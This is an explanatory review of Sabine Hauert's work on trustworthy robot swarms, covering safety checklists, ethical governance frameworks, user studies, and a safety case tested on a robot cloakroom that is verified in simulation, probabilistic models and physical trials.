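# Sabine Hauert on trustworthy and explainable robot swarms

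## Hauert's account of trust in robot swarms

Sabine Hauert is Professor of Swarm Engineering at the University of Bristol, where she leads a team of about 20 researchers working on swarms that range from nanoparticles for cancer treatment to robots for logistics and environmental monitoring. According to her own summary in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (2026), she previously engineered nanoparticle swarms at MIT and deployed swarms of flying robots at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

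A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local interactions, without a central controller. The idea comes from ants, termites and flocking birds, and for about two decades robot swarms were mostly confined to laboratories. As engineers try to move them into storerooms, farms and hospitals, they face the question of why anyone should rely on machines whose joint behaviour no one has programmed directly, which they could put off while working in the laboratory. Hauert and her colleagues in computer science, ethics and regulation have worked on that question since about 2020.

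### How a swarm works, and why it is hard to predict

In a February 2021 episode of the Living With AI Podcast, *Should we Worry about Swarm Robotics (Or simply rebrand as Flocking Robots?)*, Hauert used the example of fetching a box of masks from a storeroom. In a warehouse like Amazon's, a central computer has a map and the location of the box, and sends a robot to it. The company has designed the building around the robots. In Hauert's version, a food bank or small workshop buys a box of ten robots, and someone there sends a request from a phone. The robots have no map, and no central computer directs them. They wander and inspect the boxes they come across until one of them finds the masks. Hauert conceded that this might be less efficient. However, the owner needs no special building, set-up or training, and the system has no single point of failure.

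No robot's program contains an instruction to search the whole room. The search is an emergent behaviour of the group, which arises from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings. Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2022), in *Stochastic behaviours for retrieval of storage items using simulated robot swarms*, tried something close to this in simulation. Their robots had simple sensors and got competitive results just by moving at random and sampling nearby boxes. Adding one small rule, a bias in direction based on a compass reading, drastically improved performance. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap swarm, but it also illustrates the difficulty, because a minor change to each robot had a large effect on the group, and the team had to run the simulation to find out how large.

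The first difficulty is therefore predicting what a swarm will do. Hauert said on the podcast that people may understand the local rules very well and still find the outcome less obvious than they would like, because the robots follow those rules in a complicated world. Her team starts everything in simulation because nobody can keep track of tens or hundreds of interacting robots in their head. But she said rules that work in simulation often fail on the physical robots, a difference roboticists call the reality gap.

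A swarm's behavior is also hard to explain. If boxes pile up against a door, an engineer might inspect every robot's program and find nothing wrong, because the cause may lie in how the robots happened to meet in that room.

Assurance is the planned work that produces evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, point out that engineers can specify a single robot's properties in the conventional way, but the system's performance depends on what the group does, which changes with the number of robots and their capabilities. Engineers therefore need requirements for the swarm as a whole, in a form they can use to develop, check and monitor it. Existing industry standards offer little help. They generally run from requirements through design and implementation to testing, all before deployment,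 and rely on someone being able to write complete requirements at the start. Abeywickrama and colleagues want standards that extend past deployment and allow continuous certification while the system runs.

The robustness usually claimed for swarms also needs qualifying. With many robots and no leader, losing one should not matter much. But Hauert Lab's *PhD studentship to work on safe swarms* (2020), an advertisement for a doctoral researcher, noted that this holds "in theory", and that research had shown faulty or deliberately disruptive robots to have a large effect on the group. A robot that keeps moving and passes on wrong information could do more harm than one that stops and becomes an obstacle, because its neighbours react to it.

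### Trust, and what would justify it

Trust here means a person's or community's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness means the properties of the system that would justify relying on it. People can trust an untrustworthy machine or distrust a trustworthy one. A talk description, Complexity Digest's *Engineering a swarm* (2025), states Hauert's goal as swarms that "are, and should be, trusted", which covers both trust and trustworthiness.

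Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that a system can follow every safety rule and still not be accepted, and that people also have to be able to see that it is safe. They describe an automated car trying to cross a market square full of slow-moving pedestrians. The safest policy is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but that could take hours, while a car that creeps forward makes progress. They suggest that trustworthiness may depend on many factors, including explainability to different users, robustness in uncertain environments, security, regulation and attention to human values.

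Engineers look for evidence of trustworthiness through verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose in the real world. If the food bank's swarm had to deliver any box within five minutes, verification would check whether it does so, perhaps by mathematical analysis, simulation and trials with physical robots. Validation would check whether five minutes is soon enough for the volunteers, and whether the robots still work when people leave trolleys in the aisle. A swarm could pass verification but fail validation because nobody thought to write a requirement about trolleys. Emergent behaviour makes such omissions more likely, since it is hard to list in advance everything a swarm might do.

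*Trustworthy Swarms* (Wilson, Chance, Winter and colleagues, 2023) brings these concerns together for swarms. The review has eleven authors, with the roboticist James Wilson listed first and Hauert last. Hauert presented it in July 2023 at the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, near Edinburgh. Its central claim is that putting swarms to use depends on technical, human and societal trust, which are interrelated. Roughly, technical trust concerns confidence in how the machines perform, human trust concerns the people who deal with them, and societal trust concerns the wider public whose acceptance swarms need.

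Wilson and colleagues begin with how a swarm's technical properties help build trust. Proficiency is how well the swarm does its job. Scalability is whether it still works when the owner adds forty robots, robustness is whether it survives breakdowns, and adaptability is whether it copes when someone rearranges the shelves. They then turn to human–swarm interaction, the study of how people understand, monitor and control swarms. This differs from supervising a single robot because an operator cannot watch fifty machines at once, and an instruction to one may have little effect on the group, or an unexpected one. The third part of the review covers techniques for specifying, verifying and validating swarms. Wilson and colleagues end by suggesting advances that may help build trust among users and in society.

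The word "may" is appropriate because research on robustness can establish that a swarm keeps working after a breakdown, but finding out whether people then rely on it more requires studying people. Later work gives the link some support. In a trial with 20 novice users of an automated cloakroom, *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* found that performance and reliability affected trust more than the style of the robots' movement did.

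The claim that the three kinds of trust are interrelated also implies that they can conflict. Adaptability is a technical strength in a swarm, but it makes the swarm harder to predict, and people tend to trust what they can predict. The research project behind the paper started from this conflict.

### The Node in Functionality

The project was the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality, which ran at Bristol from November 2020 to April 2024. UKRI, the national research funder, put £33 million into the wider programme, according to its *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. The money supported a central hub and, at first, six "nodes", one each for trust, resilience, security, verifiability, governance and regulation, and functionality.

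Bristol received £3 million for the last of these. In the launch announcement, *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*, the bioethicist Jonathan Ives phrased the Node's question as "How can we come to trust a system that is unpredictable by design?" Shane Windsor, an aerospace engineer and the project's principal investigator, contrasted such systems with conventional products, which leave the factory with a set specification and standards to meet. A system that changes its function in response to its surroundings needs an approach that responds to those changes too. Windsor said the team was mainly interested in processes that would build trust, rather than in the technologies alone.

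Hauert was one of five co-investigators under Windsor. The others were Ives, the computer scientist Kerstin Eder, the soft roboticist Jonathan Rossiter and John Downer, who works on risk and resilience. The researchers they hired included specialists in verification, engineering ethics and regulation. The team studied three technologies that adapt in different ways: drones that learn, soft robots made of flexible materials, and swarms. Hauert led the swarm strand, in which the Node worked with Toshiba on storage and retrieval in places without special infrastructure, such as cloakrooms and pop-up distribution centres.

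When it closed, the TAS Functionality Node reported as a key finding that a system's ability to change function raises significant considerations for how people specify, design, verify and regulate it. This is a thin answer to Ives's question, because it comes close to the premise on which the funders had paid for the work. The individual outputs were more substantial. They included AERoS, a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, and methods by which a swarm robot could detect its own faults from measurements taken on board. Some of the ethical work was critical of the engineers. One paper, *Hasta la vista baby*, argued that people in technology misuse the word "autonomy", a form of which appears in the programme's own title.

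Seven members of the team also spent four hours in a Bristol shopping centre on a Saturday in September 2023, where they spoke to more than 50 adults and children, according to the TAS Functionality Node's *Showcase our use case* (2024). They asked people what word they associated with "trust", and what excited or frightened them most about living with autonomous systems. Visitors could also try to paint a picture with a robot swarm. The event was a public conversation rather than a survey, since the group was small and made up of people who had chosen to stop and talk.

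### Public worries about swarms

Hauert had heard those fears before. On the Living With AI Podcast, which the programme's hub produced, the host suggested that "swarm" makes people think of locusts and wasps. She agreed that the word has a problem and that fiction has made it worse, since fictional swarms "usually go terribly wrong". She cited the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a story about robots built to pollinate flowers ends badly. But she said people also marvel at termite mounds and flocks of birds, and she thought the way to overcome the fear was to make useful swarms.

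As evidence she described conversations her group had held with firefighters, bridge inspectors and people who organise storerooms in shops. The group asked them about their current work and what they would need from a tool, and science fiction did not come up. This method is helpful because a person thinking about a cluttered storeroom has something definite to judge. The conversations are weaker evidence about bystanders, such as people who live under the flight path of a drone swarm, because their stake differs from that of people who might have gained from using the robots at work.

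The host also asked about a swarm falling into the wrong hands. Hauert talked mostly about accidents. She mentioned a safety checklist she had written with her colleague Edmund Hunt, then distinguished applications by how much could go wrong. Small, friendly robots in an undemanding setting would do little damage even if all of them had faulty software. Other swarms could be safe by design. She liked the idea of tiny biodegradable robots that jump across a field to take measurements, because the worst outcome is that they miss some of the field and then decompose. More complex robots would need formal verification, thorough testing and cyber security. She said only that her team was exploring whether swarms might have some built-in protection against hacking. She did not address the possibility of an owner putting a reliable swarm to bad use, which better engineering would not prevent.

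Two guests, Richard Hyde, a law professor, and Alan Chamberlain, who worked on the creative industries for the hub, discussed the interview afterwards. Hyde thought swarm robots needed "a better PR officer". Chamberlain said people form trust partly from reputation, by telling each other what worked and what let them down, so the podcast itself might influence how listeners saw the technology. If he is right, a team can produce sound evidence about its swarm and still have limited control over whether the public trusts the swarm.

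Hauert said the field was only starting to analyze trust in robot swarms properly, and she named "what makes a swarm trustworthy?" as a question her project still had to answer.

### From simple robots to specialised ones

By 2026 Hauert's picture of the swarm had changed. In the abstract for a keynote she gave that May at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, in Paphos, Cyprus, she argues for moving beyond the traditional swarm of many simple, identical robots that sense and communicate only locally. She proposes specialised robots that use advances in AI, perceive their surroundings in more detail and exchange information globally or nearly so. They would have "shared situational awareness", a common picture of what is happening around them, and would work in fields such as medicine, construction, agriculture and logistics.

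The change took time. On the podcast in 2021, Hauert had described a trade-off between the number of robots and the ability of each. Her examples ranged from some ten trillion nanoparticles with no onboard computer, through a thousand coin-sized machines called Kilobots, to groups of twenty to a hundred much more capable robots. She expected the capable robots to grow smarter and share what they perceived, still without a leader or a central computer. The keynote emphasizes these smaller groups of more capable robots.

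The requirements Hauert sets for swarms on people's behalf have hardly changed. In the abstract, she still calls for systematic ways to engineer transparent emergent behaviours that people can design, monitor, control and validate, and she asks engineers to design swarms with the communities that will live with them.

Those demands become harder to meet in some ways. Her earlier case for safety rested partly on simplicity, since a robot with three short rules and a biodegradable body has few ways to fail. A robot that interprets a scene with a large AI model has many more, and an engineer cannot find them by reading a list of rules. Wider communication may also spread one robot's mistake through the whole group faster than local communication would. But a shared picture of the room could give a human supervisor a single view to look at instead of ten robots' partial views. The one-page abstract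 sets a direction but reports no experiments, so it leaves open which of these effects will be stronger. Hauert now leads a project on trustworthy swarms for city-scale logistics, which the University of Bristol's *Professor Sabine Hauert* lists as running from September 2025 to August 2030.

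## The harbour swarm: a safety checklist and ethical governance

The safety checklist that Hauert mentioned on the podcast is *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020), published in August 2020. It lists ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they use a swarm outside the laboratory. Hunt and Hauert wanted engineers to ask these questions early, while the design could still change. They start from a standard engineering definition of safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and widen it to include the social setting in which the robots will work.

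The example is an imagined swarm of 100 small floating robots, called bubblebots, in an enclosed harbour. Each robot measures pollution in the water around it and shows its reading with a coloured light. The robots also share their readings so that together they can show the state of the whole harbour and move to mark the source of any pollution.

### Ten questions for a hundred robots

Hunt and Hauert first ask whether the use is ethical and whether it is legal, and they want both questions answered before any testing. Monitoring pollution is a good cause, but the team would still have to consider privacy and harm to others in the harbour. It would also have to follow environmental, maritime and health and safety rules, and might need public liability insurance. Third, they ask whether anyone can analyse a failure, and suggest a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that keeps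 short-term recordings of what the robots sensed, communicated and did. Fourth, they ask whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. An operator on the harbourside could broadcast a stop message, and the robots would pass it on and gather in one area for collection.

The other six questions cover physical harm, behavioural harm and security. Hunt and Hauert ask about each twice because some of a swarm's dangers, like its abilities, emerge from the group.

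| | A single robot | The whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Can one robot hurt people, animals or the environment? It should be too small to damage boats and too big for seabirds and fish to eat. | Can the emergent behaviour hurt them? A hundred robots might disturb feeding animals, or damage boats by crowding together. |
| Behavioural harm | Can one robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? Its light might show the wrong colour. | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour do so? The swarm might miss pollution or raise a false alarm. |
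| Security | Can someone hack one robot? An attacker might hijack its communications, reprogram it or falsify its readings. | Can someone subvert the emergent behaviour? An attacker might slip in impostor robots or add a fake pollutant to the water. |

Even if every robot were small, buoyant and low-powered, the robots could still do damage by piling up against a boat. Engineers would need a rule that keeps the robots apart, because a better hull would not prevent this. Similarly, someone could mislead the swarm by tipping a fake pollutant into the harbour, without touching a robot and even if every sensor worked correctly.

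The two questions about behavioural harm lead to different remedies. Suppose a passing boat or a bird disturbs one robot's sensor, and the robot's light starts to flicker or stops matching the lights around it. This injures nobody, but people on the harbourside may worry for no reason and begin to doubt the whole swarm. Hunt and Hauert would test individual robots to find the settings that give a steady signal, formally verify the program where possible, and have neighbouring robots flag the faulty one.

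The whole swarm might also show clean water when the water is polluted. Faulty robots could have fed bad readings into the shared picture, or every robot could be working as designed and the engineers could have chosen poor rules for combining the readings. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, could disrupt the harbour's work. Both are harder to notice than a flickering light or one robot that disagrees with 99 others, because all the robots show the same wrong colour and neighbours cannot flag an error they share. Someone outside the swarm therefore has to check its results. Hunt and Hauert suggest starting with pollutants that are not critical to safety and that a person can easily verify. For dangerous ones, they would require formal verification or thorough testing in simulation and reality, perhaps with an approval process like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines.

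Some of Hunt and Hauert's answers conflict with each other. The stop command brings a hundred robots together in one place, which causes the crowding they want to avoid, and a hacker could hijack the channel that lets an operator halt the swarm. They made the questions overlap on purpose so that engineers would look at a danger from several sides, but they do not work through conflicts like these.

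They also briefly apply the questions to warehouse robots, where the concerns include human labour, battery fires, blocked exits and industrial espionage. They suggest robots that can work without identifying their loads, because a rival might want to learn what a company is handling.

Hunt and Hauert call all this "systematic, albeit theoretical", and they set no threshold for a satisfactory answer. The engineers who build the swarm would be judging their own work. This is a particular problem for the ethical question, since a roboticist has no special authority over what a harbour community should accept. To bring in local norms, Hunt and Hauert suggest "mutual shaping", in which users learn about a technology and researchers revise it in response to users' feedback.

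### What users wanted from a swarm

Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) had tried this with 37 people in *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*. Hauert, one of the nine authors, later described the conversations on the podcast. Twenty-three of the participants came from fire and rescue services, two British and one Spanish. Eight worked in or knew about storage, in settings that included a food bank, a charity shop, a museum, a large retailer and the space industry. Six were engineers and inspectors who looked after bridges. The researchers asked participants about their work and its difficulties, explained what a swarm was, and then discussed imagined uses of one.

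The firefighters mostly wanted information. They said they may arrive to find the address is wrong, or people are trapped in a building reported as empty. They liked the idea of robots that could find casualties, map a building, relay messages or light up the way out. Few wanted robots to put out the fire. The firefighters pointed out that a robot could feed the flames with oxygen by opening a window. Fifteen of the 23 chose semi-autonomous robots, which can do some tasks alone but remain subject to human input.

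People in the other two fields also wanted robots to do only some of the work. People at the charity shop would have let robots sort donations but not price them. Bridge inspectors thought robots could help in culverts and other tight spaces, but did not think a robot could replace tapping concrete with a hammer and listening for hollow areas. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues call the part of a job that people want to keep for themselves "the art of the profession", and advise engineers to find out what it is before deciding what to automate.

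Most participants would trust a swarm if it met certain conditions. Firefighters wanted robots that were quick to deploy, kept out of the way and gave them short, relevant information. They also wanted timestamped data for their internal investigations, which is close to what Hunt and Hauert proposed with their black box. One firefighter said of reliability that "the first time it fails that's it". The museum wanted proof that a robot would not collide with an exhibit. An industrial warehouse wanted the system to meet safety regulations first, and expected this to be difficult because no such regulations existed for swarms. Bridge inspectors insisted on getting every robot back, so that none would contaminate natural habitats.

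The large retailer refused altogether. It already had a centralised robotic system, and it wanted to know at all times where each item was and why. Better testing would not change this, because the retailer objected to decentralised control itself. Its view may not be unusual. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) write in *Towards applied swarm robotics* that industry often sees decentralised swarms as impractical compared with centralised, high-performance systems, and they argue that swarms should use central components where these help. Hauert's more recent proposal for robots with a shared picture of their surroundings might also partly meet the objection.

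The firefighters filled in the same questionnaire before and after their session. The number who thought "many" robots would be most useful rose from three to ten, and the number who were very or extremely likely to accept a robot's help rose from 18 to 22. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues count this as a success for mutual shaping. But researchers who develop swarms were the ones explaining them, the second questionnaire came straight after the session, and there was no comparison group. A rise in approval also shows only that the researchers influenced the users. The list of conditions and refusals is better evidence of influence in both directions, because it gave the engineers something to design for. The studies were qualitative, and the researchers did not claim to measure what users in general think.

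### Governance over a swarm's whole life

*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) discusses who should judge the answers. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wrote the first draft with Hauert. Matimba Swana and Jonathan Ives were the other authors, and the Node in Functionality partly funded the work.

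They first explain that existing frameworks for robot and AI ethics are not sufficient because engineers want emergent properties in a swarm, but must fix them as bugs in a conventional machine. They add that people need new ways to oversee swarms because each robot decides its own next action and a swarm may contain tens to millions of robots.

When Winfield and colleagues compared Hunt and Hauert's ten questions with a general classification of ethical issues in AI, all ten fitted existing categories such as safety, accountability and controllability. The questions supplement existing methods with a layer for risks that arise at the level of the swarm.

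The main method is ethical risk assessment, a structured search for ethical, social and environmental harms and ways to reduce them. Winfield and colleagues take it from a British standard, BS 8611, which lists 20 ethical hazards with advice on reducing each one. An ethical risk assessment of a delivery robot would cover collisions, as a conventional one would, but also lost jobs and residents' unease about a camera passing their doors.

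The process starts before anyone has designed a robot. The organisation behind the swarm presents its concept to a group of stakeholders, which might include community representatives, council officers, lawyers, regulators, environmental groups, and the organisation's own engineers and managers. The group considers whether the swarm would be ethical, beneficial and, at least in principle, legal, and it can reject the concept. Engineers no longer answer the first two questions of the checklist alone. If the group accepts the concept, the designers write the requirements with its help, and a team of designers and stakeholders carries out the first ethical risk assessment. The team revisits this assessment after the simulations, the trials with real robots, and verification and validation, and can send the design back for changes and further tests.

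Once the swarm is at work, its operators log what each robot senses and does, where the robots are, and every human intervention. If an accident causes harm, they may have to withdraw the whole swarm. An independent team then uses the logs and witness testimony to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. The operators must act on the team's recommendations before the swarm goes back to work. Near misses also need investigating, though the swarm might be able to keep running in the meantime. Winfield and colleagues report that no one had yet studied accident investigation for swarms, and they suggest starting from work on social robots.

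A governance board oversees the operation. Its members would be stakeholder representatives, the operations team leader and one or more independent experts, one of whom would chair it. The board appoints the accident investigators and can require operational changes if it finds serious safety issues or a breach of the agreed values. During a probationary period, it monitors the swarm closely, with direct access to the data. If unexpected behaviour is rare enough, the board moves to lighter oversight, but it returns to close monitoring after a serious accident. When the swarm is retired, the operators should find another use for the robots or, if they can't, recycle them.

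The board's biggest advance on the checklist is its power to require changes, but Winfield and colleagues do not say where that power would come from. They quote the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's complaint that breaking ethical codes has no consequences. A board that a company set up voluntarily and could dissolve at will would have the same weakness. Winfield and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to cover robot swarms and to class some as high-risk, but they do not connect the board to it. A licence, a contract with the city or ownership of the robots could give the board real authority.

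### Couriers on every street corner

Winfield and colleagues propose community ownership for a swarm of couriers, one of their four worked examples. Small ground robots wait on every floor of a building or on every street corner. A resident calls one to fetch a parcel, a pastry from a café or something from a neighbour, and over longer distances the robots pass items to each other. The example is relevant to Hauert's current project on city logistics.

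The assessment lists ten risks and rates two of them high. One is that local people will not trust the swarm, perhaps because robots lose things, block pavements or carry drugs. The suggested remedy is for communities to design the robots with the engineers, and to own and control them. Residents could then decide what the robots carry and where they go. Swarms are well suited to this because they don't need a central computer to run them.

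The other high risk is unequal access, since richer communities could afford robots and poorer ones might not. Winfield and colleagues suggest government investment to put robots in every community, but they concede that this may require a centralised service. That would replace local ownership, which is the proposed remedy for distrust.

There is a similar conflict between protecting privacy and investigating accidents. The robots should delete camera images as soon as possible to protect privacy, but accident investigators need a record of what the robots sensed. Winfield and colleagues do not propose a retention period, so a real stakeholder group would have to negotiate one.

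They also offer no evidence that ownership would lead to trust. People will plausibly be more comfortable with a robot they helped to design and can send away. But the retailer in the 2020 interviews would presumably have controlled its own swarm and still did not want one, because it could not see why each item was where it was. Residents may want explanations as well as control.

### How far to rely on the assessments

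All four swarms are fictional, and Winfield and colleagues assigned the risk ratings themselves. The ratings estimate how likely each outcome is, not how bad it would be, so distrust of the couriers ranks above collisions only because they think it more likely. One of the high ratings elsewhere does match what users had said, though. In an example with firefighting drones, they worry that the swarm will put out a fire someone lit on purpose, such as a barbecue or a controlled burn, and they require human oversight before it acts. The firefighters in 2020 had wanted a person to make decisions of that kind.

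Winfield and colleagues grant that ethical risk assessment is subjective and may not reveal every risk, so they recommend a team with mixed backgrounds. Their 2025 assessment of a swarm similar to the harbour one, with hundreds of robots, gives an idea of how much results can vary. It lists three risks, all rated medium: loss of trust in the readings, confusion over who owns the robots, and harm to the environment, including "robot-bergs" of machines that clump together. It leaves out the hackers, impostor robots and fake pollutants that had worried Hunt and Hauert, but it adds a useful idea, a QR code on each robot so that a passer-by can find out whom to contact. Winfield and colleagues meant only to pick out salient issues, and they keep the ten questions as part of their framework. That seems wise, because a team that used only the shorter list could miss an attack that Hauert had helped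 to describe five years earlier.

In her 2026 keynote abstract, Hauert still cited the checklist for safe swarms and the framework for ethical ones. Kegeleirs and Birattari, who are not among her collaborators, cite the framework and the user studies in a discussion of ethical and regulatory barriers, but neither apply nor criticise them. They also report that no one had yet deployed a robot swarm commercially or industrially, so a governance board in mid-2025 would have had no commercial swarm to oversee.

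*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) takes a different approach and cites neither the checklist nor the framework. Its example is a swarm of drones that drives birds away from airport runways. The author assigns numerical penalties to outcomes, from 121 to 130 for injuries and from 41 to 70 for poor flocking. The author also proposes running many simulated scenarios to see how the drones handle conflicts between values. With numbers, another team could repeat the assessment and find exactly where it disagreed, which is difficult with a rating of "medium". But someone still has to choose the numbers, and the author accepts that quantifying ethics will remain a challenge.

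## The robot cloakroom: building and testing a safety case

The Bristol researchers have developed one example, a robot cloakroom, from written requirements through to physical robots. At a public event with 50 to 10,000 visitors, a swarm would take people's coats, store them and bring them back. The coats travel on carriers, small platforms that a robot drives under and lifts. Each robot has cameras, laser distance sensors and Bluetooth for exchanging messages with nearby robots, but it cannot see the whole room.

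One danger is that the robots block a fire exit. If a robot with a broken wheel stops near the door, others might get stuck trying to steer round it, and the group could block the door even though most of the robots are working as designed.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), whose ten authors include Hauert and Eder, sets out a process for dealing with hazards like this. The process leads to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team adapted it from AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning. Engineers in both fields have to vouch for behaviour that nobody programmed line by line, because it comes from training data in machine learning and from the robots' interactions in a swarm. The team therefore kept the six stages of AMLAS and replaced learning with emergence.

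### From a hazard to a number

In the first stage, engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and what it should achieve, and then look for hazards, such as blocked critical paths in the cloakroom. They trace how one robot's failure could affect its neighbours and then the whole group, and they write safety conditions for the swarm as a whole. Abeywickrama and colleagues draw these effects as a simple chain of events, but warn that real failures are hard to separate into distinct causes.

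In the second stage, the engineers turn these conditions into requirements they can measure. The examples for the cloakroom include the following:

- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.
- Every robot outside the delivery site must move at least every 100 seconds.
- A robot within 3 metres of a visitor must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second.
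- During 1,000 seconds without faults, the robots may come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in total.

The limit on stationary robots is the closest of these to the blocked exit, and its strictness depends on the size of the swarm. In a swarm of N robots, fewer than 0.1 × N may be stationary. For five robots that is fewer than 0.5, so none may stop. One robot may stop only if the swarm has at least 11. Abeywickrama and colleagues also list a looser limit of 20%, but this still allows no stationary robots in a swarm of five, because one robot is exactly 20%. The 100-second rule adds no further restriction, since all five robots already have to move far more often than that.

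The limit on close encounters raises a different problem, because it could make the cloakroom too slow. If a robot has to come within 2 metres of a visitor to hand over a coat, the swarm can return at most nine coats in about 17 minutes, and 50 visitors would need well over an hour. A venue could avoid this with a counter that keeps people further away. But a swarm could meet the requirement as written and still be useless as a cloakroom, which is the kind of problem validation is supposed to find.

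A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team tested all but one in a simulation of its laboratory. The exception was a rule that the swarm may work only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots, which is a demanding condition for a public event. The team based its thresholds partly on what its robots could realistically do, so a fire officer might want different ones.

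### From a number to evidence

In the third stage, which covers data, engineers decide which conditions their tests must include, how often to repeat them and what to measure. The definitions have to be precise. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. To find out whether the swarm blocks an exit, the engineers would need every robot's position over time, both in normal runs and in runs with broken wheels or lost communications.

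In the fourth stage, they design the rules that each robot follows and test whether the swarm does its job. They can write the rules by hand, borrow them from nature or evolve them. The fifth stage is verification, and the best method depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests for a faulty wheel, because its movement is hard to describe mathematically. For the limit on stationary robots they prefer a probabilistic model, which can estimate how long robots stay in each state.

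In the last stage, the engineers test the software on the physical robots in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm. Beforehand, they write down how they expect reality to differ from the earlier tests. For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest starting in a controlled storage area where the robots cannot get in the way of the emergency services. If the engineers find a problem during a test, they go back to an earlier stage.

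At every stage the engineers also fill in a template that links safety claims to the evidence for them, and the six completed templates make up the safety case. In their 2023 paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe what a safety case for the cloakroom should contain, but they leave a full worked example to future work and do not show that the swarm is safe.

### A model that counts robots

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) supplied some of the missing evidence by testing a reduced version of the cloakroom. Five robots looked for three carriers and took them to a deposit area along one wall. Each trial lasted 200 seconds in an arena 3.7 metres square. The robots moved at random and avoided obstacles. There were no visitors, and the robots did not have to match coats to owners.

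The 2023 examples contain no rule specifically about fire exits, so the team wrote one. No robot may enter a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres around an exit in one corner, and no more than one robot may be in the amber buffer zone, 50 centimetres wide, that surrounds it. The team also kept the 10% limit on stationary robots.

It then built a mathematical model of the swarm with six states. A robot can be searching for a carrier, picking one up or dropping one off, and each of these activities has its own collision-avoidance state. Suppose that a searching robot has a probability Pa of having to avoid something at the next step and, if it does not, a probability Ps of finding a carrier. Three things can then happen:

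- It starts avoiding an obstacle, with probability Pa.
- It moves on to picking up a carrier, with probability (1 − Pa) × Ps.
- It keeps searching, with probability (1 − Pa) × (1 − Ps).

If Pa were 0.3 and Ps were 0.1, for example, the probabilities would be 0.30, 0.07 and 0.63.

The model counts how many robots are in each state rather than tracking each robot. Five robots with six possible states have 7,776 combinations, but only 252 if it does not matter which robot is which. The reduction is much greater for large swarms.

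Others had built models like this, but according to Abeywickrama and colleagues, earlier work linking several levels of modelling had not used data from actual simulations. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, took a reading every second, averaged the readings across trials and sorted the resulting probabilities into five levels. They also marked when robots were in the red or amber zone. They built further models of the exit rule from ten trials in a more detailed simulator, which includes friction, collisions and sensor noise and runs the same code as the physical robots.

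The team checked the models with PRISM, a program that explores every state a model can reach and calculates how likely particular events are. The team wrote roughly 55 properties to check, such as the probability that a robot enters the red zone within a given time. When a model breaks a rule, PRISM can produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. With the data from the simple simulator, PRISM found a counterexample that reached the red zone at step 11 of 200.

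### The rule the robots broke

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the physical trials. In those trials, external cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not affect the measurements.

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation (10 trials) | Physical robots (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
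| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

This is not surprising, because the robots' programs didn't include the exit's location. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots spread evenly over the arena, at least one would be in the zone a little under half the time. The measured times are lower, perhaps partly because the robots started on the opposite side.

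Abeywickrama and colleagues present their requirements as examples of emergent behaviour that engineers could not predict from the robots' programs alone. The red zone is not a very good example, since a single robot moving at random would sooner or later enter it too. The limit on stationary robots is a better one because robots can block each other. The model built from the simple simulation also showed violations of this limit, but the team did not test the limit with physical robots.

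PRISM also showed that robots were in avoidance states more often than in states where they do useful work. The team worried about livelock, in which robots keep reacting to each other but make no progress on the job. This finding is more useful than the exit violation because someone watching a busy swarm could easily miss livelock.

The team calls its approach "corroborative", meaning that they check the results of different methods against one another. The idea comes from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2019), which Eder co-wrote. If a simulation and a physical trial give different results, engineers look for the mistake in the model, the requirement or the test, and repeat the process until the results agree.

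The agreement between methods gives good reason to believe that the violation is not a quirk of one simulator, and it would help a developer justify the cost of a redesign. But the methods are not independent. PRISM searches its model exhaustively, but the model is built from the simulations and inherits any mistakes in them. The detailed simulator and the physical robots share their code. Most importantly, all the methods use the same small arena without people, so their results could agree and still be wrong about a crowded event.

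### The reality gap

The difference between 46 and 73 seconds is an example of the reality gap. The simple simulation seems to have been even further off, since the PRISM model built from it had a robot in the red zone in 14 of 200 steps, compared with 46 of 200 for the model built from the detailed simulation. Averages over 1,000 runs are only roughly comparable with times from five physical trials, but the problem looked worse each time the tests became more realistic. An engineer using only the simple simulation would have found the violation but badly underestimated it.

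The largest relative difference was in how long more than one robot was in the amber zone, which was four times as long in reality as in the detailed simulation. The simulator may be worst at reproducing what robots do when they meet, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for studying emergent behaviour. Five trials are too few to tell, because the robots move at random and one unusual run could change the average a lot. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to this randomness and to small inaccuracies that build up over a trial.

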